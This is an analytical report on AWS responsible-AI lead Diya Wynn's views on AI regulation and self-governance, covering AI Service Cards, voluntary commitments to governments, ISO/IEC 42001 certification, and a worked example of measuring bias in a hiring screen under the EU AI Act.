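# Diya Wynn's views on AI regulation and industry self-governance

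## Wynn's work at AWS and her case for acting before the law (to March 2023)

Diya Wynn is a technologist who started the responsible AI practice at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. AWS rents out computing power and ready-made AI services, and Wynn's team advised the companies that buy them on how to use AI without doing harm. Since 2022 she has also spoken, mostly in interviews, about AI laws, technical standards and what companies should do before the law requires it. She has said little about regulation, and she speaks as an employee of a company that sells AI and is itself subject to the rules. Her remarks are still worth checking because she spent those years talking to customers the rules would apply to, and because some of what she told them was a prediction.

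Wynn and AWS use the term "responsible AI" to mean designing, building and using AI in ways that reduce harm and increase benefit, through culture, people, processes and technology together. Much of this is self-governance, meaning rules, limits and checks that companies adopt without being legally required to.

Wynn joined AWS in 2017, according to a profile in Essence that AWS sponsored. Around 2019 she was working on cloud projects and wondering how to prepare her two sons for future work. She recalled in AWS's *Responsible AI for the greater good* (2024) that she noticed how few different voices were shaping the new technology. In 2020 she took a proposal to the leadership of Professional Services, AWS's consulting arm, and the company approved and funded a practice for customers. She ran it as Senior Practice Manager, and by February 2024 her title was responsible AI lead. Her work involved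 policy well before she held a policy post. A 2023 biography from the law firm Ropes & Gray mentions meetings with legislators and policymakers around the world.

Wynn's early case for the practice was mostly about biased results and lost trust. In an October 2021 talk, transcribed in DataEthics4All's *Accelerating AI Adoption*, she presented AWS Ratio, a framework with seven "pillars" that her team used to guide customers from first plans to running systems. She cited a Gartner estimate that 85% of AI projects would give erroneous results because of bias in data, algorithms or teams, and a Deloitte finding that organisations knew of such risks but lacked the skills to deal with them. She said that people do not trust what they do not understand, and that a company that loses trust hurts its own products first and then the whole industry. She did not mention coming regulation in the talk,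 but by March 2023 it had become one of her reasons to act.

### One law and two voluntary documents

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its requirements depend mainly on how risky a use is. It bans a few uses, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leaves most others almost unregulated. It also distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The Act applies to companies outside Europe if they sell into the EU. Its requirements take effect in stages, and companies that violate them can be fined.

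The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is guidance on finding, measuring and managing AI risks. Adoption is voluntary, and NIST does not certify those who follow the framework or punish those who ignore it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It covers who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it reviews and corrects itself. The standard is not legally binding in itself, but unlike the NIST framework, it allows an outside auditor to certify a company against it, and buyers can ask to see the certificate.

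### The customers who were waiting

In March 2023 Wynn told The New Stack, a news site for software developers, that her customers fell into three groups: those who had found harm in their own systems, those who wanted to do right, and those who were waiting for regulation. She told the last group that the wait would be short, citing the NIST framework, the coming ISO standard and the EU AI Act.

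Wynn was right about the dates. NIST had published its framework two months before the interview. The ISO standard followed nine months after the interview, and by the end of 2024 AWS was advertising its own certification to that standard in *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024). The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, seventeen months after she spoke, although most of its duties began to apply later.

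It should be treated more cautiously as a forecast of regulation. Two of her three examples are not legally binding. A company with European customers had good reason to listen to her, but one that sold only in the United States could have waited for some time. American rules have followed, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but that law is aimed at developers of the largest models, and most of the businesses Wynn was advising only use or adapt such models. Even in Europe, companies were not all clear about what the law required. Strand Partners, in a study for AWS reported by ITPro, found that 68% of organisations in the EU did not understand their obligations under the EU AI Act, though AWS has an interest in simpler rules.

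The forecast was also useful to AWS, because customers who expect a law soon have a reason to buy advice now. An undated notice for an AWS session, *Transform responsible AI from theory into practice*, used the phrase "regulation right around the corner" to promote the company's help for customers. The forecast mostly came true, but Wynn was not disinterested in making it.

Wynn's advice to treat a voluntary framework as a reason to stop waiting for a law makes sense only if someone other than a regulator enforces the framework, most likely buyers. Once a standards body publishes a standard, large customers, who need a quick way to judge suppliers, start asking for it in questionnaires and contracts. A supplier that cannot show it meets the standard loses sales, so it adopts the standard and then asks the same of its own suppliers. Much of the market may already comply by the time there is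 a law.

Wynn described the buyers' side of this in an interview with Corey Quinn, the host of Screaming in the Cloud, for the episode *AWS and the Journey to Responsible AI with Diya Wynn*. They recorded it in late 2022 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, and it was released on 14 March 2023. She said companies were increasingly interested in holding their vendors responsible. They wanted to know whether a service had been built well, whether its makers had covered enough demographic groups, and how it performed. Before setting up its offering, her team had surveyed AWS staff who deal with customers. The staff reported practical questions about what other companies were doing, which tools reduce bias, and what to do about privacy. She gave no numbers, so her account shows only that some customers were asking. It doesn't show how many would have taken their business elsewhere over a bad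 answer, which the mechanism depends on.

AWS may have felt the pressure itself. When it released new documentation for its AI services at the same conference, the Gartner analyst Svetlana Sicular told VentureBeat that Amazon was catching up with Microsoft and Google, having realised that it would not be competitive without transparency. Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania professor who also works for Amazon, said the documents followed privacy and fairness audits of the software and came at a time when regulation was expected. Both explanations can be true, but if they are, the case is a poor test of whether pressure from buyers is enough on its own, because a law was already expected.

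Wynn was frank with Quinn about the limits of what AWS knew. Customers assumed that a company of its size must have seen everything. She agreed that it had seen a lot, but said that hardly any company had responsible AI fully worked out: "we don't have all the answers; we're on a journey like them". Her case for starting early can still be defended, because most of what she recommended (training staff, assigning responsibility, testing for bias) would be useful under almost any rule. Companies also need to do this kind of work to follow the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that began in early 2023 therefore probably wasted little effort, although a cautious customer could see AWS's uncertainty as a reason to wait, since early work may turn out to be the wrong work.

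### AI Service Cards

Buyers need information to hold vendors to account. AWS (2022) offered them AI Service Cards, which it launched on 30 November 2022, a few hours before Wynn spoke with Quinn. Dastin and Dave (2022), reporting for Reuters, likened the cards to lengthy nutrition labels and noted that Amazon was not the first company to publish such warnings.

AWS explained at the launch that each card has four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design considerations, and advice on deployment and performance. The first three cards covered matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing US English speech. AWS had extended the series to generative models, including its Nova family, by December 2024 (AWS, 2024).

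For example, the face-matching card, in the version AWS dates to October 2024, covers Amazon Rekognition, which compares two images and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer decides whether the faces belong to the same person by choosing a threshold, having a person look, or both. The card suggests a threshold of about 95 for checking identities and 80 for sorting holiday videos. It rules out images too blurred for a human to recognise, and refers to AWS's terms of service, which ban police use in criminal investigations.

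The card also includes results from iBeta, an accredited laboratory that tested the service on faces divided into six groups by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the service correctly matched at least 99.97185% of same-person pairs and correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of different-person pairs in every group. Those are very good figures, but they still allow about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons in the worst group. The card describes identity systems that search collections of millions of faces, and if the same rate held there, a search through one million would return about one stranger on average. iBeta's images were also sharp, well lit and unobstructed. AWS uses the example of a doorway camera to explain why a customer with poorer images should expect different error rates.

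Service Cards descend from the model card, a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with nine sections running from the model's details and intended use, through its evaluation and training data, to ethical considerations and caveats. The card centres on test results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result for some people.

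Wynn told Screaming in the Cloud that a model card was not enough for AWS because one service may use several models. A Service Card therefore describes the whole service the customer buys. It gives much more guidance than a model card on how to run the service, but can give less detail about what went into the models. The face-matching card mentions large and varied training datasets but doesn't identify them, though Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might not always be able to disclose training data.

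Wynn thought of the cards as a way to earn trust, and in Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023) she named them, along with a published strategy, as steps a company can take when the public doubts it. But AWS wrote the face-matching card itself, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the published test is typical of all the tests AWS ran, or whether the company followed the development process it describes. Mitchell and colleagues saw from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it. The iBeta test partly meets that need, for one dataset and one task. It does not address the best-known dispute about Amazon's face technology, which arose in 2019 over errors in identifying the gender of people with darker skin.

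A card also cannot show that a service will work for a particular customer. AWS acknowledges this in its launch post, where it calls the published results a starting point and urges customers to test repeatedly on their own data. In the same week, its policy director Nicole Foster wrote in *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation* that responsible AI is the shared responsibility of all organisations that develop and deploy AI systems. The advice to test is sound engineering, since only the customer has the customer's data, but it leaves part of the responsibility with buyers who wanted to hold the vendor responsible.

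Later research gives mixed support to the idea that buyers will get the openness they ask for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of openness. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, as one would expect if business customers ask harder questions. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, by the researchers' classification, and it landed in the middle group, which averaged 36 out of 100, compared with 78 for the top three. The average across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, perhaps partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies. On many of the weakest topics, which include training data and the effects of models once in use, the researchers did not expect market forces to bring improvement.

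American local government offers a closer test of Wynn's mechanism. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 questions, and vendors that want to join must do so. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). The vendors generally explained their products' purpose well, but 21 of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Many vendors saw the form as marketing, and one hoped it would "maximize the eyeballs" on the product. Some buyers did not press them. One official did not want to get technical and cared only whether the product solved the problem. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 staff, and the forms were largely public, so a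 big company negotiating privately with AWS may well learn more.

Given answers like these, the agencies often relied on outside certificates, including ISO ones, as a rough sign that a vendor was well run. This is close to what Wynn's advice assumed, that buyers would make a voluntary standard matter. But these certificates cover an organisation's practices, and Kuehnert and colleagues found nothing comparable for bias or model behaviour.

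## Her response to US lawmaking and voluntary commitments (2023 and 2024)

The United States had no general law on AI when Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, held the first of his AI Insight Forums on 13 September 2023. He was trying to work out what such a law might contain, and at these closed meetings senators heard from technology executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. Amazon sent representatives, but Wynn had a speaking engagement elsewhere. Soon afterwards, Tech Brew asked her what she thought of the ideas coming out of the forum.

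### An imperfect first law

She called the ideas "a good start in the right direction" and explained why a law would be hard to write. AI is advancing quickly, and there is much about it that nobody understands well yet. A law also has to be fair without restricting access to the technology or the ability to innovate. In her view, the first law therefore probably won't be perfect, so its drafters should include a way to revise it, such as working groups that keep up with the technology.

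Europe's experience supports her on the first point. The EU AI Act was still a proposal when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had barely considered. Her second point is harder to assess because she didn't say which rules she wanted. She presumably meant that a law should restrict access and innovation no more than necessary, since a law that never restricted them could not ban anything. But much of the disagreement about AI law is over which restrictions are necessary.

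Legislators can provide for a law's revision in several ways. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list on its own if the use falls within an area the Act already covers and is at least as risky as those listed, but the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. Adding a ban takes new legislation. California chose a weaker method for its 2025 law on the largest models. A state agency reviews the main definitions each year and recommends changes to the legislature. Legislators can also set a date for a law to expire, which forces them to decide whether to renew it. Wynn's working groups would be among the weaker methods if they could only give advice.

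One worry is that a promise to revise makes a weak law easier to pass. Public pressure fades once there is a law, and companies design products around the rules and then defend those rules. The working groups need people with time and technical knowledge, many of whom work for the regulated companies, and Amazon would be an obvious candidate for a seat. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the related complaint that Schumer's plans relied too much on audits, which leave under-resourced outsiders to police very rich companies. She called this "a fairly weak foundation". Revision can also loosen a law. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, and its legislature later postponed the start date from February to June 2026, before any company had to comply.

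In Wynn's defence, a country that waits for a perfect law has no law in the meantime, and legislators learn a lot from watching companies try to comply with an imperfect one. Her position does not in itself favour weak rules, since a first law can also be too strict. Whether it excuses weak rules depends on details she left out, such as who can start a revision, by when, and what companies have to report before then. If a weak law made companies report serious incidents, later legislators would at least have evidence for a stronger one.

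By the end of 2024 Congress had not passed a general AI law, even an imperfect one. Schumer had held nine forums by December 2023, and in May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence, and left most of the regulation to Senate committees. The forums mostly produced discussion, and Wynn had told Tech Brew that there needed to be "lots more conversation".

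### Amazon's promises to governments

In the absence of a federal law, the US government relied on promises. In July 2023, two months before the first forum, Amazon and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "an important first step", which is close to Wynn's view of the Senate's efforts. The companies promised to:

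- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-made images and audio
- publish what their models can and cannot do
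- research risks to society
- use AI on major social problems.

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They note that the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to generative models more powerful than the best ones then available, which included Amazon's Titan. It therefore did not cover much of what AWS sold, including the face-matching service described earlier.

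In May 2024 Amazon and 15 other companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. In the extreme case, a company that could not do so would not develop or release the model. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

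Wynn does not appear to have commented publicly on either set of promises. She had an opportunity in July 2024, when she gave interviews about AWS's update on its responsible AI work. In SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024), the analyst Zeus Kerravala quotes her on hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce, and on a new AWS tool for detecting them. Crouse's *AWS Summit New York 2024* (2024) begins with Amazon's White House promises, but Wynn's remarks in it are about customers, tools and new kinds of jobs. In May she had told The Letter Two (2024) that there was "no backing down" on responsible AI, but she was talking about the company's general commitment.

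Her colleagues did defend the voluntary approach. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president of public policy, said the White House commitments had become a foundation for work with governments around the world, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In July 2024, David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, wrote that it was "now very clear" that rules could protect against risks without hindering innovation, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*. Ten months earlier, Wynn had said that balancing the two was one of the difficulties of writing a law.

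### How well Amazon kept them

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the full team settled the rest. The average score was about 53%. Amazon scored 20 out of 30 (67%), the same as Meta and below OpenAI (83%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

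Amazon did best on publishing information. It got full marks for labelling AI-made content and six points out of seven for public reporting, partly thanks to its AI Service Cards. It got only one point out of three each for red-teaming and for protecting model weights. A missing point means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so Amazon may have done more than it got credit for. The score for external red-teaming looks slightly harsh, because Amazon got nothing even though the researchers noted under another question that the company reports doing it.

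The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, gave Amazon a chance to fill the gaps when it asked the signatories to describe their progress, preferably promise by promise. Google went through the White House promises by number. Amazon replied twelve days after the deadline with a general statement. It said it had tested its Nova models extensively and had worked with other companies on ways to test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Its passage on security discussed protecting customers' data but did not explain how Amazon guards its model weights, which it had promised to protect.

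The signatories' record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of them. Amazon published a framework for the Paris summit, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon, later used it to evaluate a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite.

Amazon's framework is thin by the standards of older dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, equal to the median, in a range from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). Its weakest area was identifying risks, at 11%. The scores do not measure how much of its Seoul commitments Amazon kept, because the criteria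 are far more demanding than the Seoul text and the researchers assessed only the written frameworks, not what companies do. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not just a result of impossible standards.

These promises are also a partial test of Wynn's advice to start with something imperfect and revise it. The Seoul signatories had explicitly allowed for revisions, with reasons given publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).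 The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios does not mention Amazon. Still, the companies were revising their own rules while competing with one another, and I would expect competition to put the same pressure on any law whose working groups they dominated.

Stelling and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side, pointing out that both EU and Californian rules now build on these frameworks. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as one. Legislators would have found that rule harder to write if companies had not already been publishing frameworks, so the frameworks, though imperfect, did lead to firmer rules.

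### Trust as a reason for self-governance

When Tech Brew asked Wynn about a Gallup poll in which many Americans said they did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly, she gave the advice mentioned earlier, to publish a strategy and be open about services. She also repeated her 2021 point that one company's loss of trust hurts the whole industry. She called this "a trickle-down effect" and said it ultimately limits the good uses of the technology.

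The strategy is the weaker part of this advice, since a careless company can publish a strategy as easily as a careful company can. Openness is more useful because outsiders can check at least some of what a company discloses. But companies prefer to disclose what helps them sell. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored reported what their models could do, while none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

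Wynn gave the shared loss of trust as a reason for companies to behave well voluntarily. It can also be a reason for binding rules, because a company that causes a scandal bears only part of the loss. Suppose ten companies sell similar AI services, and a thorough safety check costs each of them $5 million. Each company that skips the check causes, on average, $10 million in lost trust, spread evenly across all ten. It saves $5 million and loses only $1 million itself, so every company is tempted to skip. If they all do, each loses $10 million to save $5 million. A law requiring the check would leave each company $5 million better off than if they all skipped it.

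The result depends on how much of the damage the company at fault bears. If it bore $6 million of the $10 million, the check would pay for itself and the law would be unnecessary. That is more likely when customers can tell careful companies from careless ones, and the openness Wynn calls for helps them do so. A large business choosing between cloud providers can run its own tests and ask hard questions. Members of the public mostly can't, and the poll she was asked about concerned businesses in general.

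Companies can sometimes solve this problem together. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, knowing that another accident anywhere would hurt them all. But a federal regulator could also shut plants down. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that AI measures that need companies to act together are less likely to succeed if they are voluntary.

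Wynn did not draw this conclusion in the interview, although nothing she said rules it out. Her employer could even gain from it. A company that already pays for testing and documentation loses little when the law requires roughly the same work from it and its competitors.

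## Certification and help with compliance for AWS customers (2024 to 2026)

A company that uses AI to choose between job applicants has its own legal duties. In 2024 Wynn said that AWS should help customers with such duties, but that the work involves the customer's whole staff. "The responsibility is everyone's responsibility", she told The AI Economy, The Letter Two's newsletter, in May. She said product managers should write fairness into a system's requirements, the people who collect data should make sure it reflects all communities, and testers should check the result against the original requirements. In February she had told AWS that she often advised customers to begin by educating their own staff. She had also set up a programme, Responsible AI Champions, to train AWS technologists who could help customers put principles into practice. At re:Invent 2025 she again made the point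 that everyone is responsible, in MENA Tech's *Responsible AI is everybody's job*.

When everyone is responsible for something, each person may assume a colleague has done it. Wynn partly avoids this problem by giving people specific jobs. But she was describing how a company should organise its work, and she did not discuss in either of the 2024 interviews who is legally responsible if a system built on AWS treats people unfairly.

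### What AWS's certificate covers

In November 2024 AWS became the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard introduced earlier. The certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to generative models from several companies; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. An outside firm, Schellman Compliance, did the audit, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. A year later AWS passed its first surveillance audit, a smaller check between full audits, with no findings, as Patil reported on the company's security blog. According to AWS's *ISO 42001*, the company had also helped develop the standard since 2021. Such involvement is common in standards work, but it means AWS was certified against a standard it had helped develop.

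The certificate shows that an auditor found AWS following a process for managing AI risks. Auditors look at who approves a new service, how staff assess possible harms, and whether they fix the problems they find. The audit does not show that Transcribe works equally well for every accent, or that a customer's hiring tool is lawful. A good process makes bad results less likely, but a company can follow one carefully and still release an unfair system. The original four services also did not include SageMaker, on which customers build and train their own models.

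The certificate is of limited use under the EU AI Act too. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), on the law blog Data Protection Report, points out that the Act's heaviest duties concern the specific high-risk product, although good general governance is a helpful foundation. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the Act. Once the EU has published them in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. By May 2026, only three had even been released as drafts for comment. A company that took Wynn's advice in 2023 and started working towards the ISO standard therefore still has most of the product-specific work to do.

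AWS says its customers are not "automatically certified by association". It says only that its certificate may make theirs easier to get, presumably because their auditors can rely on it for the parts AWS runs. AWS's *New compliance guide available*, a 2026 post, adds that customers must decide which of their activities to include, put the controls in place and prove to the auditor that they meet the standard.

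### From security to fairness

AWS took this division of duties from cloud security. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects the buildings, hardware and software that run its cloud, and customers protect what they put there. If a customer rents a virtual server, AWS fixes flaws in the underlying infrastructure, while the customer updates the server's operating system. Customers rely entirely on AWS for some protections, such as the physical security of the data centre.

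Customers can't inherit fairness in the same way. The locks on a data centre protect every customer, but a model that scores applicants fairly for office jobs may not do so for warehouse jobs, where the applicants and requirements differ. AWS (2025) addresses this in its Responsible AI Policy, which applies to everyone who uses its AI services. Customers who use them to make "consequential decisions", including hiring or dismissing people, must evaluate the risks and add suitable human oversight and testing. They are responsible for all decisions they make using the services and for complying with the law, including the EU AI Act.

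### A hiring screen

A retailer with shops in the EU might use AWS to build a tool for choosing which job applicants to interview. It could train a scoring model in SageMaker on records of past applicants and use a language model in Bedrock to summarise each CV.

AWS gives the retailer documentation, including AI Service Cards for some of the services and models it uses. It also sells Bedrock Guardrails, filters that the customer can adjust. According to AWS's *Responsible AI*, the filters block up to 88% of harmful content, remove sensitive information and detect hallucinations. The retailer could use them to remove home addresses from the summaries, or to catch a summary that credits an applicant with a degree that isn't on the CV. Guardrails would not reveal that the scoring model marks women down, because a low score contains nothing offensive to filter.

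The retailer needs a bias test for that. AWS's tool is SageMaker Clarify, which checks for differences between groups in the training data and in the model's results. In her May 2024 interview, Wynn named it as early work that her team had helped create. But AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, according to a notice in AWS's *Difference in Conditional Rejection (DCR)*. Existing customers can keep using it. A retailer starting now would need another tool, though a spreadsheet is enough for the basic calculation.

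In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 male applicants pass the screen (a selection rate of 40%), as do 140 of 500 female applicants (28%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. *Disparate Impact (DI)*, in AWS's documentation for Clarify, calls this ratio disparate impact. To match the men's rate, 200 women would have to pass, 60 more than did.

A ratio of 0.70 also falls below the 0.80 threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from American employment regulation for spotting possible discrimination. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise the responsible AI field for turning this one part of discrimination law into a general measure of fairness. Under American law, an employer whose test produces a low ratio can still try to show that the test is necessary for the job. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't prove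 that a test is lawful, and the EU AI Act sets no such threshold.

The retailer cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the gap is due to chance. With 1,500 applicants, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if only 50 men and 25 women had applied, and 20 men and 7 women had passed, the ratio would also be 0.70. One more successful woman would then have raised it to 0.80.

It also doesn't show why the gap exists. The model may be penalising career breaks, which are more common among women and may have little to do with the job. Or the job may require a driving licence that fewer of the female applicants hold. The retailer should fix the first problem, but the licence may be a legitimate requirement if the job involves driving.

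Other measures can give a different answer. Clarify has eleven for trained models, and AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* warns that they cannot all be satisfied at once. Suppose the 1,500 people in the example are past applicants, and managers had judged 40% of the men and 28% of the women suitable. If the screen reproduces those judgments exactly, a measure that compares its rejections with the managers' will show no difference between men and women, even though the ratio is still 0.70. That is reassuring only if the managers judged fairly, because the measure cannot detect any prejudice the model has learned from them. Someone at the retailer has to decide which measure to trust, and needs to know how the managers made their decisions.

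### Deployer or provider

The retailer's screen falls into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Having a person review the results doesn't change that, according to draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026.

If the retailer had bought a finished screen, it would be the deployer. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the Commission's website for the law, sets out what a deployer owes. Among other things, it must:

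- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell applicants, and any affected workers and their representatives, that it is using the system
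- stop using the system, and alert the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

Rejected applicants may also have a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025).

But the retailer built its own screen, so it is probably a provider as well, even if it never sells the screen. The legal definition, reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use. If the retailer also markets the screen to other shops, it is definitely a provider.

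A provider has much more to do. It must manage risks throughout development, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, confirm before use that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database. These duties apply from December 2027, but a retailer building a system now can't safely leave the documentation until then, because it is harder to put together after the system is finished.

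A company can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an AI agent to sift CVs, which someone in HR might do with a general-purpose tool the company already has. Wynn's insistence that responsibility belongs to everyone makes practical sense here, because one employee outside the technical team can change the company's legal position.

### Who should carry the risk

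This division of duties suits AWS. The company earns money when the retailer trains, runs and tests its model, while the retailer carries much of the legal risk if the screen is unlawful. *Building trust in AI* (2025), an AWS post by Wynn's colleague Sara Duffer, describes the company's products as "building blocks for compliant solutions" and leaves customers to make sure that their own uses comply. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a detailed guide for builders, tells them not to treat it as a compliance checklist and to consult their own lawyers.

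AWS can also make money from compliance. It has joined with Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, to offer an assessment aligned with the EU AI Act, and Bureau Veritas' *Navigate the EU AI Act with Confidence* promotes the assessment as a way to gain a competitive advantage. AWS also decides how long its tools stay available, as the closing of Clarify shows, and customers still have a duty to test after a tool is withdrawn.

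The best defence of the arrangement is that only the customer knows how the service is being used. AWS does not know which jobs the retailer is filling, where it set the pass mark, or whether recruiters ever overrule the scores. All the numbers behind the 0.70 came from the retailer. If AWS were liable for every hiring decision made with its services, it would have to either inspect customers' data and approve their uses, which many customers would hate, or ban hiring uses altogether. The Commission's draft guidelines largely follow this reasoning. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the organisation that directs a high-risk use of a general tool bears the regulatory burden.

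This defence covers only what the customer knows. AWS knows more than the retailer about how its own models were trained, where its services fail and when it will change them. EU law requires suppliers to share some of this knowledge. Under *Article 25* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), as amended in 2026, a company that supplies models, tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing.

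The original provider is exempt from this second duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. AWS would probably find it hard to use that exception for hiring, since its policy allows hiring decisions as long as the customer adds safeguards. Under the draft guidelines, a system marketed for almost any purpose may even count as high-risk from the start. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the supplier's marketing suggested them. This seems more likely to affect a ready-made assistant such as Q Business than a model in Bedrock, which the customer has to build into a system first. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

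AWS therefore cannot settle who has which duties just by writing a policy. But much depends on the contract, and a single retailer has little bargaining power against AWS. Other companies may also be involved, such as the developer of the Bedrock model or a consultant who assembled the screen. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes real supply chains as often far more complex than the roles the Act lays down. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but suppliers won't have to use them. The retailer has the best chance of getting the documents and testing access it needs if it asks before building the screen, while it can still choose another supplier.

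## Her statements from a public policy post (since 2025)

By late 2025 Wynn had moved from advising customers to working on AI policy. At re:Invent that December she told MENA Tech that she worked in public policy, on "how responsible AI intersects with laws and regulations". Other AWS teams test the products and check that the company complies with new rules. Tech Talks Daily's *How AWS Is Building Trust Into Responsible AI Adoption* (2025), a podcast recorded at the same conference, gives her title as Principal for Responsible AI and Global AI Public Policy. According to Ragan Training's speaker biography, *Diya Wynn*, she engages with legislators and policymakers to help shape coming regulation. Her job now includes influencing rules that will bind her employer, so readers have more reason than before to ask who gains from her recommendations.

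She has still said little about law in public, and most of it is in the MENA Tech interview. The podcast's host reports her view that laws and standards work better when "real-world capabilities" inform them. That is sensible, although companies like Amazon will supply much of the information. Asked how to balance innovation with responsibility in a 2026 Ragan interview, *Everyone wants to work in AI. Here's what they're getting wrong*, she replied that "balance isn't the objective". She said that AI's benefits should never come at the expense of people's well-being, rights or livelihoods, and that companies that stay close to that standard don't slow down. That would be a very strict legal standard, since many useful tools put somebody out of work.

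### Do rules about harm last longer?

Wynn told MENA Tech that she did not think regulation would ever keep pace with technology, because making law, building consensus and voting take longer than developing software. She had wanted laws that legislators could easily revise in 2023, but now stressed rules that need less revision. She was encouraged that many regulators look at the harm to people and organisations instead of trying to name every model or technique, an approach she called "more durable".

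The EU AI Act contains rules of both kinds, and its rules on hiring support her view. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Commission proposed strict duties for software that sorts job applicants. The same duties will cover a tool that reads CVs with a language model, so legislators did not have to anticipate the technique.

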